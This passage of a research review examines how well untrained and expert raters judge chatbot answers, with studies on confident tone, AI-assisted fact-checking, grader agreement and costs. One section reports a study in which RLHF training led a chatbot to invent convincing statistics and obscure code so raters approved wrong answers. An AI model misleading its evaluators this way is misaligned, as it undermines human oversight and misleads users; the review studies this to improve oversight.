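The last column shows the workers' rate divided by the researchers', on the assumption that every error the workers marked was real. The cautious answers had the fewest errors, perhaps because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the workers marked the most errors in them. They trusted the assertive answers most, although these had about twice as many errors. Because this error is systematic, a reward model trained on such labels would learn to favor the less accurate style.

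The researchers' percentages are imprecise because they appear to come from only about 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones. Hosking and colleagues also concede that their ratings weren't strictly unbiased. The workers' figures come from many more answers, though, and the gap between 7.1% and 2.2% doesn't depend on the researchers' judgement.

Complicated language had less effect than a confident tone. Workers marked factual errors in 4.4% of answers full of technical terms and 5.1% of answers in simple words, which is not a significant difference.

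Lack of expertise can't be the whole explanation, because none of the topics required a degree and the instructions told workers to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. Workers earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. They also missed errors they could have found without searching. Of the assertive answers, the workers marked 2.6% as misrepresenting something in the user's request, such as the article to be summarized, while the researchers marked 19.3%. People who don't check, for whatever reason, seem to go by how an answer sounds. A Gemini rater with 15 minutes has more time to check an answer about a heart drug, but may not know what to check.

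### Good arguments for wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared people's verdicts on a chatbot's answers before and after it learned from human approval. The chatbot learned through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward-model training described in the first section.

Researchers hired 35 freelancers, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, much like GlobalLogic's super raters. Each freelancer saw a question about a story, two possible answers, and a chatbot's argument for one of them. They had three minutes and could consult the story, but the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which would have taken about 15 minutes to read properly. In a separate task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes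 to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

| Task | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model made for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the chatbot was right. Before training, the freelancers approved slightly fewer than half of its wrong answers, a little better than chance. After training, they did much worse. When the chatbot was trained with the reward model made for this task, 58.5% of all their verdicts were wrong, too many to be explained by random guessing.

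The trained chatbot made up more convincing evidence. One freelancer accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the chatbot had invented. Its programs became harder to read, and incorrect ones could pass all of the three to five tests a student wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained chatbot's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540), so they hadn't become careless. They were working in their own field, so a rater with the right degree can still approve a wrong answer if she has too little time to check it.

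In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of the effect came from training mistakes. The code cut each story so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the chatbot couldn't have worked out the answer, and the reward model received none of the story. Because the chatbot could hardly learn to answer correctly, it learned to be persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, used a newer model and let it reason step by step, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

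They corrected only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the experiment with people. Their objection is a good reason to doubt that ordinary training makes chatbots as misleading as Wen and colleagues found. It has less bearing on the raters, who did approve most of the wrong answers when the arguments were good. A reward model that never sees the story, as in the mistaken setup, has to score arguments by how they sound. One trained on labels from people who couldn't check the facts may be in a similar but less extreme position.

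### Laypeople and physicians on medical answers

Out-of-field ratings worry people most in medicine, which neither experiment covered. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected 150 patient questions and the doctors' replies from the health website HealthTap. They then had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer the same questions. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the AI answers as high for 56% and low for 44%.

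About 100 laypeople then read ten questions each. Every question came with one answer, written by either a doctor or GPT-3, and the participants didn't know which. They said whether each answer was valid and rated its other qualities from 1 to 5.

| | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
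| Complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Easy to understand | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

The order is the same in every row, so the participants may have trusted the answers they found easiest to read. Length doesn't explain the order, since all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words. Some of the doctors had clearly typed in a hurry, and one reply about taping fingers for football has several misspellings.

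A company learns very little from these verdicts, though a lay rater's complaint about a medical answer deserves much more attention than her approval. An AI answer picked at random from the 150 has a 56% chance of being in the high-accuracy group. That chance rises only to 58% if a layperson calls the answer valid. It drops to 33% if she calls it invalid, which is useful, but laypeople call fewer than one AI answer in ten invalid.

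The experiment probably makes laypeople look worse than they are. An answer counted as low accuracy even if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe", so some of these answers may have been fine. The physicians also seem to have known that an AI wrote the answers. In a follow-up, physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers well below the doctors' answers, while the ratings from physicians who didn't know it showed no significant difference. Participants were told to imagine they were patients, whereas a paid rater is supposed to look for errors.

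In a newer study, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated the same answers from several chatbots. The laypeople liked all the chatbots about equally. They found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians rated them more accurate and complete, but they tended to trust Gemini's answers more when the physicians rated them more accurate. With 15 participants, these patterns may be due to chance. If they hold up in a larger group, lay ratings could favor worse answers from one chatbot and better answers from another.

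A rater who approves nearly everything distorts pairwise comparisons less than factuality ratings. Her leniency raises the scores of both answers to the question about the father's heart, so the difference between them stays the same. Comparisons become distorted when a rater favors one kind of answer over another.

### Answers that look alike

*Style Over Substance* (2023) comes closer to measuring that preference. Crowdworkers and experts compared answers in which the researchers had deliberately varied the length and the number of errors. The comparisons produced Elo scores, which work like chess ratings. For accuracy, the crowdworkers gave short correct answers a score of 963 and short answers with several major factual errors a score of 955. Under the usual Elo formula, the chance that they would prefer the correct one is

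1 / (1 + 10^((955 − 963)/400)) = 51%

When both answers were short, the crowdworkers chose almost at random. The experts were good at spotting the factual errors, though they missed some. Google's argument about combined ratings depends on raters' errors being random, like those of the crowdworkers.

The results are similar for emotional support. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), laypeople and experts scored the same AI replies on three qualities, named Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. Pairs of laypeople agreed poorly, with coefficients of 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the laypeople's average score matched the experts' average moderately well, at 0.53, 0.51 and 0.41, so much of the disagreement must have been noise that averaging removed. Some of the gap between laypeople and experts remained, and the experts' own agreement on Endorse was only 0.40.

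These experiments suggest that out-of-field ratings are noisy when two answers look alike and favor the better-looking answer when they don't. The dangerous diltiazem answer looks better than the other one. How often each situation occurs in a vendor's work is unknown. But companies often want to know whether a new version of their chatbot is better than the old one, and new versions tend to differ in style.

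The evidence on length is more mixed than the evidence on confidence. In *Style Over Substance*, experts strongly preferred longer answers when judging helpfulness, while crowdworkers preferred them only slightly. Hosking and colleagues found that workers liked longer answers until the text became repetitive. Longer answers are often more helpful, but preferring them becomes a mistake when the extra text is wrong and the rater can't tell.

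### Search results or an AI verdict

A company could keep its untrained raters and give them help with checking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. They recruited raters from Prolific, screened them for general competence but not for fact-checking skill, and asked them to decide whether each sentence was accurate. The raters could search the web and spent an average of about two and a half minutes per sentence. The researchers compared their decisions with those of other, high-quality raters, who were not specialists in each subject.

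Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote 80.6%, and an AI system that searched the web 87.7%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, though, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote. Sending only those sentences to people raised the accuracy for the whole set to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on these hard sentences. Unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Raters who saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had picked out from them were right 73.3% of the time. None of the other kinds of help made a significant difference overall, including the AI's reasoning and its verdict. The reason becomes clear when the sentences are split by whether the AI was right:

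| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

Raters who saw the verdict followed it too often. If their overall accuracy was around 70%, they must have been right only about 45% of the time when the AI was wrong. Raters who saw only the evidence did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong, probably because they still had to decide for themselves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI.

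When Jain and colleagues collected more ratings with the search evidence and took a majority vote, accuracy on the hard sentences reached 84.5%. Combining these votes with the AI's confident verdicts on the rest gave an accuracy of 91.3% for the whole set, the best result in the study.

The benefit disappeared in a later round with the same pool of raters, who had by then practiced the task. Unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the whole set, up from 75.1%. The search evidence no longer helped raters, and the combination of reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their scores. Some of the improvement may have come from weaker raters dropping out. Still, practice seems to help at least as much as a good assistant, and a vendor that keeps replacing its raters loses that benefit.

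Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, got less encouraging results on a wider range of tasks. Rishub Jain led both projects, so this study isn't fully independent of the earlier one. Its 416 raters judged 3,957 items, from questions of fact to deceptive behavior by AI systems. Three raters judged each item, and the researchers used the most common answer.

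In one version, the AI model Claude Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts, filled in those it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy hardly moved, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with Sonnet and 64.5% with Gemini. But the raters corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes:

| Assistant | Raters right where the AI was wrong, without help | Raters right where the AI was wrong, with help |
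|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, suggesting answers | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini, filling in parts | 36.2% | 21.8% |

In some cases, Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its three suggestions was right. The suggestions were in random order, and raters didn't know which one Sonnet preferred. Among raters who picked a suggestion in these cases, only 11% chose the right one on a test about deceptive AI behavior, and 16% on a test about values, while picking at random would have given 33%. The raters' errors leaned the same way as Sonnet's, either because Sonnet argued best for its preferred answers or because the raters shared its misconceptions.

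On a set of 300 factual items, accuracy was 26.3 percentage points lower with Sonnet's suggestions. This is partly because the study used an assistant that couldn't search the web, so it was sometimes unreliable on facts that a rater might have looked up. Shi and colleagues also caution that their comparisons are observational and don't prove that the help caused the changes. Dividing the work between people and AI according to confidence had worked for Jain and colleagues, but here it did 0.3 points worse on average than using whichever of the two was better.

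AI judges working alone have also had mixed results on specialist answers. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), pairs of dietitians agreed on the better of two answers 75% of the time, and an AI judge agreed with them 64% of the time. For mental health experts, the figures were 72% and 60%. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) compares GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with the examiners for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The two gave similar scores for style and language, but GPT-4o was far more generous on legal substance, even though it had the correct analysis for comparison. An AI judge with this weakness would be little help to a lay rater, because it would miss the same errors. Current models are much stronger, so the gap may have narrowed.

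The right help can therefore improve fact-checking, but the evidence doesn't show that it replaces expertise. Search results helped people check single sentences, which mostly required finding the right web page. They would probably help much less with an omission, such as a missing warning about diltiazem, or with questions as hard as GPQA's.

### What raters can judge without the training

Untrained raters can reliably tell when a chatbot hasn't answered the question. Hosking and colleagues measured how well workers agreed on each type of error, and found the most agreement on refusals (0.94) and the least on factual errors (0.64). They also included answers that belonged to a different question, and workers rated these below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time.

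They can also catch plain contradictions. Before the chatbot that Wen and colleagues tested was trained on approval, it sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and freelancers easily noticed. Such contradictions became rarer after the training, so this skill helps less with a polished chatbot. Assertive or complex wording had no significant effect on how many contradictions, irrelevant passages and formatting errors workers reported.

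A company could have laypeople check for missing or false sources, partly because experts often don't. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes ten experts who tested an AI system that answers questions about research papers. They were strict about numbers, tables and technical terms, but only one checked the citations without prompting. A layperson told to open every link can see whether the source exists and often whether it supports the claim. She needs time for this, as the workers who missed errors in the summaries show.

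Raters can also misjudge some qualities that seem easy to assess. In *Style Over Substance*, both crowdworkers and experts had trouble recognizing spelling and grammar errors. Hosking and colleagues found that workers underestimated how repetitive assertive answers were.

The table combines these results with some reasoning, since nobody has tested every dimension on specialist prompts.

| Rating dimension | Can a rater judge it without training in the field? |
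|---|---|
| Whether the chatbot answered at all | Yes |
| Relevance and format | Mostly |
| Contradictions within the answer | Often, if they are plain |
| Agreement with a cited or supplied source | Yes, if she has time and checks |
| Clarity for a layperson | Yes, sometimes better than an expert |
| Spelling, grammar and repetition | Only partly, and experts also struggle |
| Factuality | Only for simple claims that a search can settle |
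| Dangerous omissions | Rarely |
| Which answer is better overall | Not if it depends on the facts |

Ratings on these dimensions also affect one another. When workers saw an answer that belonged to a different question, they correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it. The mismatch didn't make the answer any less accurate, so a poor overall impression probably lowered their other ratings. A good impression may likewise raise ratings, so the tidy diltiazem answer could have scored higher on factuality partly because of its table.

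In the study by Hosking and colleagues, refusals lowered the overall score the most, while factual errors had much less influence. A rater may therefore notice a false claim and still prefer the answer that contains it. Overall scores followed the reported errors somewhat more closely when the same person had looked for errors first. A company can make raters take errors more seriously by asking about them before asking for the overall score, but this only works for errors the raters are able to find.

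## Projects that give each answer to a grader from the same field

The obvious remedy for out-of-field rating is to give each answer to someone who knows the subject. Researchers have tried this in several projects since 2025, mostly to test AI models rather than train them, and have reported how often their graders agreed. None seems to have given the same answers to raters untrained in the field, so we can't directly measure how much matching improves accuracy. But the results give a fair idea of what a company could expect from raters who know the field, and what they would cost.

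### Graders from the same occupation

OpenAI's GDPval tests AI models on professional work from 44 occupations. A task takes an experienced person about seven hours on average and usually ends in a file such as a spreadsheet or a set of slides. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that the professionals who wrote the tasks averaged 14 years' experience, and that OpenAI recruited more people from the same occupations to grade the results. An occupation is still a broad category. One participant, a technology and intellectual property attorney, might be out of her field on a divorce settlement.

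Graders read the request and any files that came with it, ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work, and explained their ranking. A human professional had made one of the pieces. The comparison wasn't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

Graders could also call a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues counted two identical verdicts as full agreement, two opposite verdicts as none, and a tie paired with a win as half. On this measure, the experts agreed 70.8% of the time, compared with 50% for two people tossing coins.

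Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's. Part of the reason is that graders agree more often by chance when one side usually wins. GPT-4o's work beat the professional's in only 12.5% of comparisons. Ignoring ties, two graders who each chose GPT-4o at random 12.5% of the time would agree in 0.125² + 0.875² = 78% of cases.

Graders who knew the field still cared about appearance. The model they liked best, Claude Opus 4.1, stood out for its formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 stood out for accuracy and lost mainly because of formatting errors. The experts weren't necessarily wrong, since layout is part of the job in a client presentation. But a company that wants to know which model makes fewer mistakes should ask its graders that as a separate question, even when they are experts.

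OpenAI also had other experts review work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. In 23% of these ratings, the second expert thought GPT-5's version was better. The form included an option to disagree with the original grader, so the second expert presumably knew the first verdict and may sometimes have deferred to it.

### Researchers who ask the questions

On SciArena, a website run by the research institute Ai2 and several universities, a researcher types in a question about the scientific literature. Two AI models answer it with citations, and she votes for one answer, a tie, or "both bad". In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) began with 102 researchers from four broad disciplines. Each had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training.

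Having researchers grade answers to their own questions is an easy way to match graders to topics, because they will mostly ask about their own work. But people also ask questions because they don't know the answer. Someone who asks about the current challenges in characterizing large RNA molecules may be able to judge whether an answer is relevant but fail to notice that it leaves out the most important challenge.

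To check the votes, Zhao and colleagues had a second expert with a closely aligned background judge 400 of the comparisons. The two experts agreed 82% of the time (weighted kappa 0.76), with agreement ranging from 78% in the humanities and social sciences to 87% in healthcare. When researchers rejudged their own comparisons after at least two weeks, they repeated their verdict 94% of the time. Carelessness or changes of mood therefore explain only a small part of the disagreement, and the rest probably comes from lasting differences in what experts know or value.

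SciArena later opened to the public. Three members of the team reviewed 150 of the new votes and couldn't judge 17 of them (11%) because the content was unfamiliar. They considered 9% of the other 133 votes wrong. Since the reviewers weren't matched to the topics, some of the votes they considered wrong may have been right.

The most useful result on systematic error is a comparison with Search Arena, a similar site for general questions. The table shows how strongly each feature of an answer pushed votes toward it (positive numbers) or away from it (negative numbers).

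| Feature of the answer | SciArena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 0.141 | 0.33 |
| More citations | 0.039 | 0.209 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.155 | 0.29 |
| Citations that are irrelevant or contradict it | −0.154 | 0.27 |

Search Arena's users rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as relevant ones, while SciArena's researchers marked answers down for irrelevant citations. The researchers also cared less about length. Both differences are what one would hope to see from people who know the field. However, the two sites had different questions and answers, SciArena removed headings and bullet points, and an AI model decided which citations were relevant. Researchers may also just be used to checking references, which they could do outside their own field too.

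### Physicians who write the criteria

OpenAI had physicians write a rubric for each question in HealthBench (2025), a test of medical answers, and an AI model then graded the answers. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 262 physicians, 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points.

To check whether the AI model applied such criteria as a physician would, OpenAI also had 186 of the physicians grade some of the answers themselves. In each case, usually two physicians judged whether an answer met a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalyzed these verdicts in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* and found that the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of verdicts were "met", physicians who answered at random in that proportion would have agreed about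 65% of the time. Kappa is therefore roughly 0.36, about half of SciArena's.

The physicians came from 26 specialties, according to National Law Review's *HealthBench*, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have matched them strictly to cases. Its researchers list differences in specialization among the causes of disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded. On average, only about 42% of a physician's cases seem to have come from that physician's most frequent specialty. Random assignment would give a figure closer to 21%, the share of the largest specialty, so some loose matching may have occurred, though physicians grading several answers to the same question would also raise the figure.

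Using specialties guessed from the questions each physician graded, Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed less when grading within their specialty. They rightly call the test underpowered. The method would also label a cardiologist as a family doctor if she graded mostly general questions. The result therefore doesn't show that a dermatologist can judge the diltiazem answers as well as a cardiologist can.

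Choosing physicians more carefully for strictness wouldn't help much either. Physician identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

Missing information mattered more. Physicians had separately labeled many of the questions by type of uncertainty:

| Type of question | Cases on which physicians split |
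|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Suppose the daughter hadn't mentioned that her father's heart pumps weakly. One cardiologist might accept diltiazem, a common choice for patients whose hearts pump normally, and another might mark the answer down because the AI didn't ask how well his heart pumps. Both know the field, so matching graders to questions more closely wouldn't resolve their disagreement. A company could reduce such disagreements by telling raters what to assume, though the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

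The AI grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI Overviews, repeated this check on 3,000 examples. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 and the physicians scored 0.681, where 1 is perfect. The study's data coders had no clinical expertise and faced 41,180 criteria, so they left the grading to GPT-4.1. But the physicians disagreed with each other on more than a fifth of cases, so matching them is a modest standard.

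### Medical successors from 2026

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that OpenAI released the HealthBench Professional benchmark together with a chatbot for medical staff. At least three physicians adjudicated each example over three rounds of review, according to OpenMFM's teaching slides, *HealthBench Professional* (2026). It isn't clear whether OpenAI matched these physicians by specialty. It did match the physicians who wrote answers for comparison, who also had unlimited time and web access. Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.4 in the new chatbot outscored the physicians who wrote answers.

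OpenAI made both the test and the product, so this result needs independent confirmation. If it holds, matched specialists will increasingly have to judge answers that are better than their own. They can often do so, but they may mark down a correct answer because it contains something they don't know.

Other new medical tests match experts to questions unevenly. For *WHBench* (2026), which covers women's health, four to six experts answered each question independently, but the panel included orthopedic surgeons as well as gynecologists. Its scoring deducts five points for failing a safety criterion and one for failing a formatting criterion, so good formatting couldn't make up for recommending the wrong drug. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), physicians curated 30 criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese cases, and an answer that meets too few of them gets no credit.

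### Medical students and subfield specialists

Some graders have only part of the relevant training. In *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) had 26 medical students grade 2,800 short answers to patients' questions about hospital stays. A physician reviewed each student's first five ratings and corrected obvious mistakes but left differences of opinion alone. The students then worked independently, with three rating each answer.

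Much of the task was careful reading. In one case, a woman asks why her mother, who had hit her head, received antibiotics. According to the hospital's notes, an X-ray showed pneumonia, but one AI system answered that the drugs were a precaution after the head injury. A medical student can easily catch this mistake, and so could many laypeople who had the notes.

| Question | All three students agreed | Fleiss' kappa |
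|---|---|---|
| Does it answer the question? | 40.2% | 0.35 |
| Does it use the hospital's notes? | 66.0% | 0.22 |
| Does it use general medical knowledge? | 45.0% | 0.16 |

Agreement beyond chance was lowest on the question that depended most on medical training. Soni and Demner-Fushman warn that practicing clinicians might judge differently, and they didn't have clinicians settle the disagreements. Still, the ratings ranked the 28 AI systems consistently, because averaging over 100 cases removed most of the random error. On whether the answers addressed the question, ranking the systems by one student's rating per answer put about 98% of pairs in the same order as ranking them by all three ratings.

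Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, matched graders to material much more closely. They had 45 scientists assess 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. They chose the papers to suit the graders, including a paper only if one of the scientists worked in its subfield. A chatbot company can't do this without leaving out the questions for which qualified graders are hardest to find.

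A second scientist repeated the work for 27 papers. The two agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but only 59.9% of the time on how significant it was. Kappa for correctness was just 0.28, which suggests agreement barely better than chance. It was this low because the scientists considered most criticisms correct and would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, a measure less affected by such lopsided data. It comes out at 0.82, which suggests almost perfect agreement.

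### From agreement to accuracy

When two graders give different verdicts and only one verdict can be right, at least one of them is wrong. Their average error rate is therefore at least half their rate of disagreement.

| Project | What the graders judged | Agreement of two graders | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Better piece of work | 71% | 85% |
| SciArena | Better answer | 82% | 91% |
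| HealthBench | Whether an answer meets a criterion | 78% | 89% |
| Soni and Demner-Fushman | Whether an answer addresses the question | 58% | 79% |
| Kim and colleagues | Whether a criticism is correct | 86% | 93% |
| Kim and colleagues | How significant it is | 60% | 80% |

These ceilings limit what matching graders to their fields can achieve with one grader per answer. If a company replaced all its out-of-field raters with people like GDPval's graders, at least 15% of its labels on similar work would still be wrong or reflect only one side of a question that experts dispute. Comparing the ceilings across projects doesn't show which graders are best, because the tasks differ in difficulty.

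Agreement sets no corresponding minimum. Suppose that GDPval's graders are each right with probability a and make independent errors. They then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

which equals 0.71 if a is 82%, but also if a is 18%. The figure alone can't distinguish good graders from graders who are usually wrong. Years of professional experience make 82% far more believable, and in that case a majority of three graders would be right about 92% of the time. But experts can share errors too, for example if they all trained before a guideline changed.

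*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reuses GDPval's tasks with an AI judge instead of human experts. Three AI models agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of verdicts, slightly more often than the human experts had, though ties were counted differently. This doesn't show that the models know accounting better than accountants, because they may have learned the same preferences from similar data.

In medicine, *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) argues that clinical graders should be held to the level of agreement among humans, not to perfection. It cites a study in which physicians gave the same score for a final diagnosis only 52.6% of the time. That standard is fair for deciding whether an AI grader can stand in for a physician, but meeting it doesn't show that either the AI or the physician is right.

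Experts also disagree because their judgments are inconsistent, which more training in the field can't fix. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same borderline breast biopsies a second time and repeated their own diagnosis in only 53% of cases.

### What matching costs

Patwardhan and colleagues found that grading a comparison took over an hour on average, and 109 minutes when an expert saw the task for the first time. At median wages for each occupation, a first review cost $86, an estimate they say is probably too low for people this experienced. They collected nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 across 220 tasks. Grading each model would therefore cost roughly $94,000 to $170,000, though ranking several pieces of work at once would reduce the cost.

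The scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues spent 469 hours on 109 sets of reviews, or 4.3 hours per set. That is about seven minutes per criticism, including reading the paper.

Judging a chatbot's answer should cost much less than judging a day's professional work. OpenAI has paid specialists hired through Mercor $100 an hour. At that rate, a 15-minute task costs $25, compared with $5 for a GlobalLogic super rater. If a fifth of tasks are specialist and the company sends only those to graders from the same field, the average cost per task rises from $5 to 0.8 × $5 + 0.2 × $25 = $9. A cardiologist who needs only three minutes for the diltiazem comparison costs $5, the same as a super rater who takes 15 minutes.

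Untrained raters can cost more than experts on very hard questions. According to an estimate from the GPQA exam, matching one expert would take about 37 untrained raters, who would cost $185 in total.

The company also has to recognize specialist prompts and find someone to grade them. Sorting prompts by broad subject is now fairly easy. Borgohain and Mariathas used an AI model to assign nearly all of 3,671 HealthBench prompts to one of 26 medical specialties, although they don't report how often physicians would have chosen the same specialty. Finding graders is harder, because a company needs enough work in each field to keep its specialists available, and a question about a rare disease might go ungraded for days.

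Companies can save money by asking experts to write reference answers instead of grading. In the study by Soni and Demner-Fushman, clinicians wrote one answer for each of 100 cases. A program then scored each AI answer by how closely it resembled the clinician's, and these scores put about 78% of pairs of AI systems in the same order as the students' ratings did. This method is more useful for comparing systems than for judging a single answer, since an answer can closely resemble the clinician's and still name the wrong drug.

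AI judges are cheaper still. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. But on a set of SciArena votes without ties, the best AI judge matched the researcher's choice only 65% of the time. Both tests used models from 2025. GDPval's grader was itself built on an OpenAI model, GPT-5, and it agreed less with the experts when it judged work by OpenAI's stronger models.

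## Skipping, partial rating and forced rating compared

Vendors can't always find a rater from the right field, so they need a rule for raters who receive a prompt outside their field. A vendor can make them rate it anyway, let them skip it, or ask them to rate only the parts they understand.

An invented example shows how forced rating and skipping affect the labels. Raters compare two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, 200 of which are outside the rater's field. They pick the better answer 85% of the time in their field and 55% of the time outside it. The 85% figure is about the most that a single GDPval expert could achieve, given how often those experts disagreed. The 55% figure is close to the estimate for non-experts on GPQA's questions, so it is probably too low for everyday questions about health or tax.

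| Rule | Right labels | Wrong labels | No label | Accuracy of all labels | Accuracy on the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced rating | 790 | 210 | 0 | 79% | 55% |
| Skipping, and nobody else takes the prompt | 680 | 120 | 200 | 85% | No labels |
| Skipping, and a rater from the field takes it | 850 | 150 | 0 | 85% | 85% |

Forced rating lowers overall accuracy by only six percentage points, to 79%, and a company might attribute the drop to tired raters. The overall figure doesn't show that labels on the 200 out-of-field prompts are only slightly more accurate than coin tosses. Compared with skipping those prompts, forced rating adds 110 right labels and 90 wrong ones.

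Skipping without reassignment also produces a misleadingly high average. The company gets 85% accuracy on the prompts it has labels for, but learns nothing about a fifth of its prompts, which are probably among the hardest. Reassignment fixes this but, by the previous section's estimate, raises the average cost per prompt from $5 to $9, plus whatever the first rater earns for reading a prompt and passing it on.

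### Three raters per prompt

Companies often collect several ratings for each prompt and use the majority verdict. If three raters are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term covers the case where all three are right, and the second the case where exactly two are.

| Accuracy of one rater | Accuracy of a majority of three |
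|---|---|
| 85% | 94% |
| 55% | 57% |
| 45% | 43% |

Voting helps most where raters were already good. It would take a vote of more than 100 raters who are each right 55% of the time to match one rater who is right 85% of the time. If the wrong answer is slightly more attractive, so that each rater is right only 45% of the time, extra votes make the result worse.

With three votes on every prompt, forced rating has an overall accuracy of 87%, compared with 85% for reassignment. But it costs $15 a prompt instead of $9, and only 57% of its labels on the 200 prompts are right.

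Errors stop being independent when raters rely on the same cue, such as confident wording or tidiness. Suppose the tidier answer is better on half of the 200 prompts and worse on the other half. Raters pick the right answer 80% of the time in the first half and 30% in the second, so each rater is still right 55% of the time overall.

| | Tidier answer is better | Tidier answer is worse | All 200 prompts |
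|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Majority of 3 | 90% | 22% | 56% |
| Majority of 101 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | 50% |

A crowd of 101 raters is less accurate here than a single rater, because it nearly always chooses the tidier answer. The diltiazem question belongs in the second half. A company could check for this problem by including gold questions whose tidier answer is wrong and seeing whether raters do much worse on them than on other gold questions.

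### What happens to a partial rating

Google's 2024 rule asks Gemini raters for partial ratings, and their effect on the labels depends on what the company stores. Suppose that on each of the 200 prompts, the rater prefers the tidier answer on style and notes that she can't judge the facts. As before, the tidier answer is better half the time.

| What the company does | What it gets from the 200 prompts |
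|---|---|
| Stores the preference as a judgement of style and leaves factuality blank | 200 usable style labels and no false information about facts |
| Does the same and sends the facts to a specialist | The style labels, plus 170 right and 30 wrong overall labels |
| Stores it as an overall preference and keeps the note | 100 right and 100 wrong labels, which it can find and remove |
| Stores it as an overall preference and drops the note | 100 right and 100 wrong labels, which look like all the others |

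In the last case, partial rating produces worse labels than forced rating, because raters who follow the partial-rating instruction ignore the little they know about the subject. They would use that knowledge if they had to judge the whole answer.

A note is easy to lose because training data usually has no place for it. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) sets out the standard format, in which each comparison consists of a prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. A company that wants to use the notes has to act on them before it converts its ratings to this format.

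The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends labeling style separately to counter raters' preference for long answers. For fluent wrong answers, it recommends fact-checking, expert labels, and retrieval of outside sources.

### A payment rule that rewards skipping

Raters who are allowed to skip questions still need a reason to do so. Many crowd workers are paid for each question they complete, so a worker who doesn't know the answer earns more by guessing than by skipping. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) presents a payment rule that makes skipping more profitable for such a worker.

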